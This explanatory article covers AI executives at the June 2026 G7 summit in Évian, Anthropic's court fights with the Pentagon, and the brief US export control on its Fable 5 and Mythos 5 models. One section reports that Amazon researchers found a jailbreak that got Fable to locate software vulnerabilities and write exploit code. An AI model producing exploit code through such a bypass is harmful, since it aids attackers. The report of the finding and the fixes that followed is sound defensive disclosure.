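# AI company chiefs at the June 2026 G7 summit and the claim that they were treated like heads of state

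## The G7 and its guests from business before 2026

On 17 June 2026 the leaders of the Group of Seven (G7), a club of rich democracies, had lunch with about a dozen technology executives in Évian-les-Bains, a French spa town on Lake Geneva. The guests included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Commentators compared the executives to heads of state and their companies to countries. How well that comparison holds depends partly on what the G7 is and how it had dealt with businesspeople before. That history makes the lunch look less new than it first appeared.

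### What the G7 is

The G7's members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The presidents of the European Council and the European Commission also attend on behalf of the European Union, but Malay Mail (2026) explained before the summit that the EU does not count as one of the seven and never holds the rotating presidency. Six countries held the first summit in 1975, at Rambouillet in France, and Canada joined a year later. Russia belonged from the late 1990s until the other members excluded it in 2014 over Crimea, and the group was called the G8 during those years.

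The G7 is a series of meetings more than an organisation, with "no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members", according to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2025). Each year one of the seven countries takes the presidency, organises, staffs and funds the meetings, and decides which other countries to invite. The founders wanted it this way. The French president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing and the German chancellor Helmut Schmidt were fed up with the formality of large international bodies, as the Global Summitry Project's *G7 Overview* recounts. The host can therefore invite a company chief without a treaty amendment or a vote.

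The outcomes of a summit are informal too. After the 2007 meeting in Heiligendamm, Germany, Polly Botsford pointed out in the *Law Gazette* that summits produce pledges, communiqués, agreements and declarations, but not laws. No court can enforce a G7 declaration, but it carries political pressure, which Botsford thought could be stronger than law. There is some evidence that governments feel this pressure. In *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (2026), John Kirton of the G7 Research Group, a University of Toronto project that tracks whether members keep their promises, puts their compliance at 74% for summit commitments on AI and quantum technology and 91% for the digital commitments of 2025. These figures call for some caution because governments write their own commitments and can make them easy to keep.

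Under Japan's presidency in 2023, the G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI systems. Italy's presidency added a way to certify companies that follow the code, and Canada's added a statement on getting small businesses to adopt AI. The Next Web's *Altman, Amodei, and Hassabis are heading to the G7* (2026) noted that none of this amounted to enforceable regulation.

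### Rank at the table

Of the seven national leaders at Évian, only Donald Trump and Emmanuel Macron were heads of state, meaning that they formally represent their countries. Trump also runs the government. The other five were only heads of government. Their countries' heads of state are King Charles for Britain and Canada, the emperor for Japan, and largely ceremonial presidents for Germany and Italy.

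Writers often confuse heads of state with heads of government. Quartz described "heads of state" from all seven countries convening at Évian. Two French ministers made the same mistake in their foreword to the French Economy Ministry's press dossier, *Présidence française du G7* (2026), though its introduction correctly says "heads of state and government". Calling a technology executive a "quasi-head of state" is therefore loose journalistic usage. The charitable reading is that the hosts treated the executive as they would treat one of the leaders, whether heads of state or of government. This can be checked, because diplomats mark rank in fairly visible ways.

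The group photograph is the best-known example. At the 2017 summit of the G20, a larger group of major economies, the host stood in the middle, between the previous host and the next. Heads of state stood in the front row and heads of government in the second. McHugh (2017) reported in *Protocol pushes Trump to the edge — of G-20 photo* that guests such as the chiefs of international organisations went to the back, "no matter how much summit experience or international clout they may have". Mark Carney, then head of the Financial Stability Board, stood in the back row; nine years later he came to Évian as prime minister of Canada. Hosts can change the order. In 2024 Italy put Pope Francis, a guest but also a head of state, in the centre of the G7 picture (Bloomberg, *G-7 Leaders Gather for Historic Family Photo With Pope Francis*, 2024).

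A bilateral, or "bilat", is a formal meeting between two parties at a summit, normally two governments, usually with both flags behind the chairs. Leaders have little time at a summit and many people asking for it, so a bilateral with a company chief would be stronger evidence of that company's standing than a photograph or a place at a crowded lunch. Trump's schedule for Évian included bilaterals with the leaders of France, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and India, according to *Promising Prelude to Evian’s Significant Performance* (Kirton, 2026).

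Businesses normally take part in the G7 less directly, through a group called Business 7. It consists of the industrial federations of the G7 countries and their European counterpart, according to the Italian Foreign Ministry's *Italian Deputy Prime Minister and Minister of Foreign Affairs and International Cooperation*. Its representatives meet the host before the summit and hand over a list of proposals. In 2024 they gave theirs to Giorgia Meloni, the Italian Government reported, which ended their formal role. France had 13 such "engagement groups" for 2026, covering civil society as well as business.

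### Executives who met the leaders earlier

Leaders have sometimes given executives more access than that. On 20 July 2000, the day before a G8 summit opened in Okinawa, several of the G8 leaders met the leaders of four developing countries in Tokyo. Executives from Sony, Cisco and Sun Microsystems joined them for the second half (G8 Information Centre, *Summit Meeting in Tokyo*, 2000). President Clinton missed the meeting and sent his treasury secretary, but called it "unprecedented" in his *Statement on the Tokyo, Japan, Group of Eight Meeting* (2000).

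The closest precedent for Évian came in 2011, also in France and at a president's initiative. Nicolas Sarkozy put the internet on the agenda of the G8 summit at Deauville, in Normandy, and asked the industry to hold a conference in Paris first. More than 1,500 people attended on about eight weeks' notice. Six of them then went to Deauville and spent an hour with the leaders on 26 May, according to the organisers, the e-G8 Forum (2011). Maurice Lévy of the advertising group Publicis led the delegation. The others were Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, Eric Schmidt of Google, Hiroshi Mikitani of the Japanese online retailer Rakuten, the Russian investor Yuri Milner and Stéphane Richard of France Telecom.

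They sat with the leaders. A news agency caption published by CBS News places Zuckerberg at the working session between Mikitani and José Manuel Barroso, the president of the European Commission. A technology chief had therefore sat beside one of the summit's leaders 15 years before reporters made much of Sam Altman's seat next to Trump in 2026.

It is unclear what the six gained from their hour with the leaders. *Facebook founder Zuckerberg tells G8 summit* (Wintour, 2011) reports that Zuckerberg told the leaders excessive regulation would not work. The G8's *Deauville Declaration* (2011) praises openness and private investment in its text on the internet, and it welcomes the Paris forum. It also affirms the need for national laws to enforce copyright and calls for common approaches to protecting personal data. Officials known as sherpas prepare these declarations in advance, so an hour's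 conversation had little chance of changing much. The leaders said, in a passage quoted by beSpacific, that they had agreed on principles "in the presence of some leaders of the Internet economy", which describes the business guests as witnesses to an agreement between governments.

Commentary on the Deauville session was similar to later commentary on Évian. On the day of the session, The Independent asked who were really the most powerful people on earth, the politicians or the internet chiefs. Lévy said the gathering of internet leaders would become an annual event, according to the Bangkok Post. But if Kirton's count is right, no summit held a similar session until 2026.

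Many reports called the Évian lunch a first. Kirton did too, on 14 June, writing of the G7's "first-ever summit with CEOs". Two days later Kirton called it the second time in the group's history, after Deauville, that leaders would meet the private sector "in a formal session during the summit itself". The later description is better. Tokyo does not count under that definition, because it took place before the summit and in another city. Most of the G7 leaders also met executives in Italy in 2024 to talk about infrastructure, but *The PGII at the 2024 Apulia Summit* (Rampersad, 2024) describes that as a side event. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was among those executives, according to a notice in Telkom University's *Satya Nadella berpidato di KTT G7 2024*. Évian was still the first G7 summit to hold a formal session with the chiefs of AI companies, and the first that the heads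 of the three leading laboratories all attended, as Behram (2026) pointed out in *The Company They Keep*.

### A Danish ambassador and a stage in New Delhi

The idea that technology companies resemble countries also predates the lunch. In January 2017, Denmark's foreign minister, Anders Samuelsen, announced that the country would appoint an ambassador to the technology industry. He argued that firms such as Google and Microsoft affected Denmark as much as whole countries did, and in May the job went to Casper Klynge, until then ambassador to Indonesia, as The Local (2017) reported. In an interview quoted by the USC Center on Public Diplomacy, Samuelsen also said that these companies "have become a type of new nations".

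Klynge described the job more cautiously, telling Reuters (2017) that Denmark would continue traditional diplomacy but also had to work out what relationship it could have with the big companies. The post gave those companies no new legal standing. Ambassadors ordinarily present their credentials to a head of state, but Klynge was dealing with an industry, which had nobody to receive them. A later holder of the post moved the ambassador's base from Silicon Valley back to Copenhagen, leaving a team in California for the daily work. The Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador explained in *Denmark Seeks to Strengthen European Tech Diplomacy and Global Engagement* that the dialogue with the companies had matured. Ambassadors to countries, however, are usually based there. The post gave Denmark a useful way to lobby large firms and hear from them early, under a title borrowed from diplomacy.

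When Samuelsen spoke, OpenAI was a small research laboratory and Anthropic did not exist. Dario Amodei left OpenAI and in 2021 founded Anthropic with a group that included his sister Daniela, promising a clearer focus on safety. OpenAI, based in San Francisco, became famous in late 2022 with the chatbot ChatGPT. Anthropic makes most of its money by selling its Claude models to other businesses. Both companies were still private in June 2026, though each had filed confidentially for an initial public offering.

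Demis Hassabis, one of the three executives said to have been treated like heads of state at Évian, runs Google DeepMind, a division of Google. DeepMind was an independent British company until Google bought it in 2014. Hassabis reports to Sundar Pichai, who runs both Google and its listed parent company, Alphabet.

In February 2026, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. He called 13 technology leaders on stage as part of a commitment to more "inclusive and multilingual" AI, took Altman's hand on one side and Pichai's on the other, and got the whole line to raise their arms together. Altman and Amodei, who stood next to each other, would not hold hands and raised their fists instead. *How Modi's AI handholding moment backfired* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Altman later said he had been confused. The clip went viral as a story about the rivalry between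 the two men's companies, but it is at least as interesting for how Modi used the executives, who were there to decorate a scene he had arranged.

### The invitation to Évian

News that Altman would attend the G7 came out on 3 June 2026. According to Free Malaysia Today's *OpenAI CEO Altman will attend G7 in France* (2026), a source confirmed his attendance to the news agency AFP, while the American broadcaster CNBC, citing OpenAI, reported that Macron had invited him. Many outlets then repeated as fact that the invitation was personal. One report collected by the news aggregator Ground News in *Sam Altman Is Heading to the G7 Leaders Summit in France* added that the French side had not confirmed it. The story is probably true, since Macron courts technology investors in person. According to Quartz, he exchanged text messages with Masayoshi Son of the Japanese group SoftBank before SoftBank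 announced plans to spend up to €75 billion on data centres in France. But the evidence that Macron personally approached Altman comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in publicising it.

The French presidential office released the guest list on 12 June, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Executives Plan to Attend G7 Summit* (2026). Reuters' *Tech executives to attend G7 summit as leaders address AI, online safety* gave 11 names and said there could be more. Five were from American groups: Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Alex Wang of Meta and Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce. The other six ran or represented much smaller firms: France's Mistral AI, Canada's Cohere, Germany's Black Forest Labs, Britain's Synthesia, Japan's Sakana AI and India's Sarvam AI. Chan's *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026) added Italy's Domyn.

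With Domyn included, every G7 country had at least one company represented. A list of the world's most powerful AI firms would not have covered every member. The hosts seem to have chosen partly by nationality, which suggests that they saw many of these guests as national champions accompanying their governments rather than as powers in their own right.

France made reducing global economic imbalances the top priority of its G7 presidency, with digital policy as one of seven tracks. Macron's office said that the leaders would discuss a declaration on protecting minors online, then talk to the executives over lunch about regulation, AI infrastructure and networks. CNA's *Macron winds up G7 with AI, Trump dinner* (2026) reported that Macron described the aim as to "improve cyber security and protect our children and our democracies". In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official played down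 expectations, saying that Trump would come to talk about AI, trade and crime, and that the meeting would seek consensus without producing signed deals.

Of the three big laboratories, only OpenAI said much before the summit. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told CNBC that Altman's top concern would be youth safety, followed by the risks of the most advanced models in cyberattacks and biology, and that the company expected a set of voluntary commitments from the industry. Youth safety was an easy choice because the G7's digital ministers had already agreed on protecting children online in late May. OpenAI also held an event on youth safety alongside the summit, and the speakers included France's ambassador for digital affairs and AI, according to OpenAI's *Youth Wellbeing and Empowerment in the Age of AI*. Anthropic and Google confirmed only that their people were coming. Kirton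 guessed that all of them also shared a more commercial interest in having one coordinated set of rules across the G7 instead of eight different ones.

By the time the summit opened, Canada and the Europeans had a more urgent worry, because the US government had just barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two most advanced models and the company had switched the models off for everyone. On his way to Évian, Carney said in a speech in Dublin that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI", Chan reported.

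## Washington's disputes with Anthropic and the order of 12 June

The order that worried Carney was Anthropic's second serious clash with the Trump administration in 2026. The first, over the military's use of Claude, was still in court when the leaders met at Évian. In that dispute, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models more freely than the company allowed, whereas in the second the Commerce Department wanted fewer people to have them.

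### The Pentagon and "all lawful uses"

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company loosened its usual terms for national security work but still barred the military from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what happened next, drawing on the appeals court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of the defence department (now called the Department of War), told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

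The Pentagon understandably objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations its product may support. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor that keeps control over lawful military uses creates "operational uncertainty" for the people who depend on it. That is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but the government went much further.

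On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger government systems. They also barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, "even if unrelated to the military", as Judge Rita Lin later summarised it (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Hegseth formalised the designation on 3 March. Three days later his department's chief information officer gave staff up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

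Lawfare's live coverage of a hearing explained that Anthropic had to bring two cases because Hegseth had relied on two supply-chain laws. In the San Francisco case, Lin provisionally blocked the designation in March, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*, and struck it down permanently on 27 August. Lin called the government's evidence "slim". The judge found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it the process that the Fifth Amendment requires before such a penalty. Lin wrote that an empty appeal to national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", as the Daily Journal reported. MeriTalk pointed out that the Pentagon could still lawfully choose another AI supplier, which addresses much of Thayer's concern.

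The Washington case, by contrast, has gone against Anthropic. In April the federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend the second designation, although the judges thought that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" in the meantime (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). The designation was therefore in force when Amodei had lunch with Trump in June. On 25 September the court upheld it by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for concluding that Claude's continued presence in its systems was a security risk under a 2018 procurement law. Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

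The rulings concern different laws, so neither cancels the other. The California decision removed the wider ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. The Washington decision allows the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Its lawyers argued that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, with no need to show hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). They also argued that the decision conflicted with Lin's ruling. The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that day that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings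 in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for a forecast, but the September ruling may well not be final.

### An executive order and a letter

In June the administration issued two documents on advanced AI models within ten days. Both deal with models that are good at hacking, so they are easy to confuse, but they have little else in common.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for AI developers. Under this framework, a developer could ask the government whether a new model's cyber capabilities make it a "covered frontier model". If they do, the developer could give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted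 partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. Trump specified that this part of the order does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Amodei a private letter. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report republished by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick based the letter on export-control law, which normally limits the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad, rather than on the executive order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called it the first known use of export-control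 powers against a particular frontier model.

Anthropic had already done much of what the executive order envisaged. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards before the launch. The think tank CEPA wrote that the government had "reviewed and cleared" the model. "Cleared" is too strong, because the framework did not yet exist and would not have included a clearance. But Anthropic could reasonably have thought that officials knew what it was about to release.

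### What the government was worried about

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer of these safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners, for finding and repairing weaknesses in software.

Lutnick did not explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic later confirmed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that they were prompted by a report from researchers at Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

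The administration and Anthropic disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both versions. According to David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. He said the administration asked Anthropic to repair the fault or withdraw the model, and used export controls only when the company refused. An official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* likewise said that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak.

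The published evidence mostly favours Anthropic, although much of it comes from the company itself. Anthropic tested the claim on other models and reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own older Claude Opus 4.8 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He rejected the suggestion that a call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted it, saying, "It wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He said that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation carries out such assessments. According to Anthropic, researchers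 from that centre tested Fable's safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, because strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap, but the government has not made a convincing public case that Fable's had one.

Some people suspected that the export control was revenge. Hegseth gave them grounds by celebrating it and writing that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. Rozenshtein also noted that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. But the Amazon report was real, and Anthropic itself thought the problem worth fixing. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI, which had no such quarrel with the Pentagon, to limit the release of GPT-5.6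 to vetted partners. It seems more likely that the government was nervous and had a poor opinion of Anthropic than that it planned a punishment.

### Is using a chatbot an export?

The order's legal basis was weak. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department tell a single company confidentially that it needs a licence, effective immediately. Officials had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. The letters involve no public consultation, and Kessler told the House committee that other agencies had not reviewed this one because the law did not require it.

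Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions Lutnick cited. One concerns technology for military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but Lutnick applied it to nearly every foreigner without saying what military-intelligence use the models had. The other allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security.

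Even if the models count as controlled technology, it is doubtful that letting someone use them amounts to exporting them. A person who asks Fable a question gets back an answer, while the model's weights, the billions of numbers needed to run a copy, stay on Anthropic's servers. Export rules do treat the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, but the department's 2016 guidance says that potential access alone is not a release. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The essay therefore calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a chatbot's reply as a release of the model.

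The government's best answer is probably that access can leak some of the technology through distillation, in which a rival sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. In reply, the essay compares distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules for foreigners inside the country do not cover finished programs.

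Rozenshtein was less critical of the government and found its legal framework at least plausible on its face. For example, a model's output might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop hacking tools. But that would justify controls on particular answers more easily than a ban on all foreign use. Rozenshtein also noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, because the existing rules had not traditionally covered it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order on these grounds, and a week later the government lifted the controls.

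### Off for everyone, then back

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday and took effect at once. It ordered the company to cut off foreigners in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but not Americans. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers that night. Its older models stayed available. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* understates the scope of both the order and the shutdown, describing the order as aimed at access from outside the United States and the shutdown as affecting foreign users.

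Anthropic complied but objected that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop new releases by all the leading developers. It also repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had argued for much the same power in an essay earlier that month, so his complaint was about how the government had intervened rather than the fact that it had.

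Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, while Lutnick was travelling with Trump to the G7. Three days later, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked, among other things, whether weaker, unrestricted models had the same abilities, what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted, and who in the administration would decide. No published standard existed, so nobody outside the government could have answered them.

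Washington lifted the restrictions in two steps. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him as reserving the right to change that list "at any time". Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for both models, ending the controls after 18 days, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Customers around the world could use Fable again from 1 July. Mythos returned more slowly, as Anthropic continued to consult the government about which other partners, at home and abroad, should have it.

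Anthropic made concessions to get the export controls lifted. It trained a new filter that, by its account, blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests from programmers. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for government research. Some of this continued work the company had been doing for nearly two years. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* presents the commitments as the condition for lifting the controls. That seems about right, since Lutnick had already cited Anthropic's promise to work on standards and releases in his letter of 26 June.

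The episode also changed the executive order's practical effect. The framework was still formally voluntary, but a company thinking of ignoring it would have to consider what had happened to Fable. When a congressman asked Kessler in July how the government could get the next company to come forward voluntarily, Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

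### The allies take notice

Carney told reporters in Ireland that the shutdown showed a need to "build out and diversify", Chan reported. Canada and the European Commission had already decided to tackle the problem that the order illustrated. Scott (2026) reported in *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies' Widening Rift* that the Commission had published a package of proposals on technological sovereignty on 3 June and that Canada had released a national AI strategy a day later.

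The Commission reacted mildly. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said on 14 June that measures of this kind should not discriminate against partners, but that the new models "raise serious cybersecurity concerns" (Reuters, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*). He called it a "shared challenge", The Decoder reported. The Commission probably saw little to gain from a public row with a government whose permission it now needed. Politicians not responsible for obtaining it were blunter. The liberal group in the European Parliament strongly condemned Trump's decision in a statement, *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models* (Aziz-Rohlje, 2026). Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug infrastructure they control. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model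 sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) collects many such reactions.

Two Brussels researchers tied the shutdown to the summit. Zach Meyers of the think tank CERRE told Chan that the shutdown showed how Europe, Canada and others could be "in an extremely vulnerable position" if they lost access to advanced models. *‘Making China the elephant in the room’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies as saying that the other six G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset", and reports his view that the United States was opening an era of weaponising its AI against traditional allies.

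Renda's second claim goes too far. The French law professor Théodore Christakis argued in *The Anthropic episode* that the order might reflect a legitimate security concern or a disproportionate response, but that nobody should read it as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. The details support him. Lutnick did not single out any ally, American customers also lost access to the models, and the government asked Europe for nothing in return for lifting the controls.

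Meyers's point still holds despite this objection, because the allies were vulnerable whether Washington had meant to hurt them or had not thought about them. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had suddenly lost Fable. They could not quickly switch to a European model of the same quality. The nearest candidate was France's Mistral, and Nolan noted that its models lagged behind the American ones. The Commission hoped to triple the EU's data centre capacity, but only over five to seven years, and it had not yet confirmed how its plans would be funded.

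Within three days of a launch, the US government had taken a leading company's best models off the market worldwide with one letter. Customers abroad lost access through a decision that neither they nor Anthropic had made, and Anthropic could not restore it. The Europeans understood that the decision lay with the US government. By 25 June Brussels had held talks about restoring access, which its own cybersecurity agency had also lost. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reported that these talks were with the White House, not with the company.

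## The lunch, the seating and the bilateral meetings of 17 June

Lunch on the last day of the summit began almost an hour and a half late. The French presidency had scheduled it for 12:30 p.m. under the title "Ensuring a safe, fast and efficient deployment of artificial intelligence" and had planned to close the summit two hours later, according to the G7 Research Group's *Program for the 2026 G7 Evian Summit* (2026). The session started at 1:55 p.m. and lasted about 110 minutes, according to the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026). POLITICO's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* gives the length as "more than two hours". The Japanese figure is probably better because it comes with a starting time and from a government whose prime minister attended. The reporters may have included the greetings.

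The hosts let photographers in but closed the talks to the press, and there appears to be no public transcript. Almost everything known about the talks therefore comes from people who were there and had their own reasons for describing them. OpenAI released parts of Altman's speech. Several executives spoke to reporters afterwards, some by name and some anonymously, and a few governments published summaries that mostly covered what their own leaders had said.

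### Who was in the room

All the leaders of the G7 and its partner countries took part in the lunch, according to Macron's closing remarks (*Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, 2026). The partner countries, which France had invited to some of the sessions, were Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea. Trump brought his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and Lutnick, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules*. Anthropic's chief executive was also at the lunch, five days after Lutnick had cut off foreign access to the company's best models.

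The G7 Research Group's *Participants* (2026), dated four days before the lunch, wrongly lists Shigeru Ishiba as Japan's prime minister. Ishiba had already left office, and his successor, Sanae Takaichi, came to Évian. Japan's foreign ministry and the Indian news agency IANS both name Takaichi.

Reports also differ on how many executives attended. POLITICO counted 11, WOKV's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026) reported "more than a dozen AI bosses", and Macron said "around a dozen". The best figure is 12, because Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed 12 companies after the event (misspelling India's Sarvam AI as "Salvum"). They are the 11 on Reuters' advance list plus Italy's Domyn. POLITICO may have used a list without Domyn.

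Not all of the guests were chief executives, although the Japanese ministry called them that. Sarvam sent a co-founder, Pratyush Kumar. Two of the largest companies there sent people below their chief executive, as a government might send a minister. Meta sent Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, and Google sent Hassabis, who runs one of its divisions. Zuckerberg had gone to Deauville in 2011, so Meta was represented at a lower level 15 years later, even though its industry had supposedly become much more powerful.

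### The seating plan

Photographs show most of the seating around Trump. Altman sat on his right and Hassabis on his left, according to Axios' *New global order*, which described an AFP picture. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, seems to have sat on Hassabis's other side. He appears with Trump and Hassabis in an Associated Press photograph carried by the Bulgarian news agency (BTA, *CORRECTION France G7 Summit Trump*, 2026), whose first caption had misidentified Hassabis as Robin Rombach of Black Forest Labs. An unnamed OpenAI official told Semafor that Egypt's president, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, sat on Altman's other side.

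Macron sat between Amodei and Benioff, as a photograph in Fortune (2026) shows. Amodei was across the table from Trump, according to POLITICO. Aidan Gomez, who heads Canada's Cohere, sat beside Carney, as Hemmadi (2026) reported in *G7 leaders and tech CEOs look for common front on AI standards*.

Nobody seems to have explained publicly who chose these seats. French officials presumably drew up the plan, perhaps after hearing from the delegations, since France ran the meeting and Macron thanked "state protocol" in his closing remarks. Trump's staff could have asked for Altman, but the known seats also fit a simple rule of alternating leaders and executives, as in the sequence El-Sisi, Altman, Trump, Hassabis and Lee. With 14 leaders, counting the two EU presidents, and 12 executives, the hosts could have continued this pattern around nearly the whole table.

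If they did, some executive was bound to sit next to Trump, so Altman's place is fairly weak evidence of special rank. The seats beside Macron also suggest that the seating did not reflect rank. One went to Benioff, whose software company is not one of the leading AI laboratories, while Arthur Mensch, the head of France's Mistral, sat elsewhere. Trump and Amodei did not sit next to each other.

Executives from other industries also dined with presidents. That evening Macron gave Trump a dinner at Versailles for about 30 guests, including Bernard Arnault of the luxury group LVMH and Patrick Pouyanné of the oil company TotalEnergies, according to Leroux, Williams and End (2026), in *G7 leaders welcome Trump 'change' on Ukraine*.

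### What the executives told the leaders

Altman was the first executive to speak, the OpenAI official told Semafor. The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* shows that his best-known line, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine", comes from excerpts OpenAI released. Many outlets printed the line, but if they all used the company's text, their reports add little independent confirmation. Axios said it had confirmed key remarks by Altman, Amodei and Hassabis but did not explain how. There is little reason to doubt that Altman said the line, but OpenAI chose which parts of the speech to release.

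In those parts Altman argued that companies should develop the technology and the citizens of free countries should make the rules. He said technologists have special knowledge about AI but no "special wisdom about humanity". He expected systems of "astonishing power" within a year or two. He proposed an international forum that would set accepted standards for testing AI models, analyse their abilities and risks impartially, and give governments a place to cooperate. Once guardrails were in place, he wanted to "err toward human liberty" and let everyone on earth use the technology. He also said that OpenAI, as an American company, would obey American law, though it appreciated the sovereignty of the other democracies in the room. This was a delicate point because an American order had just cost those governments their access to Anthropic's best models.

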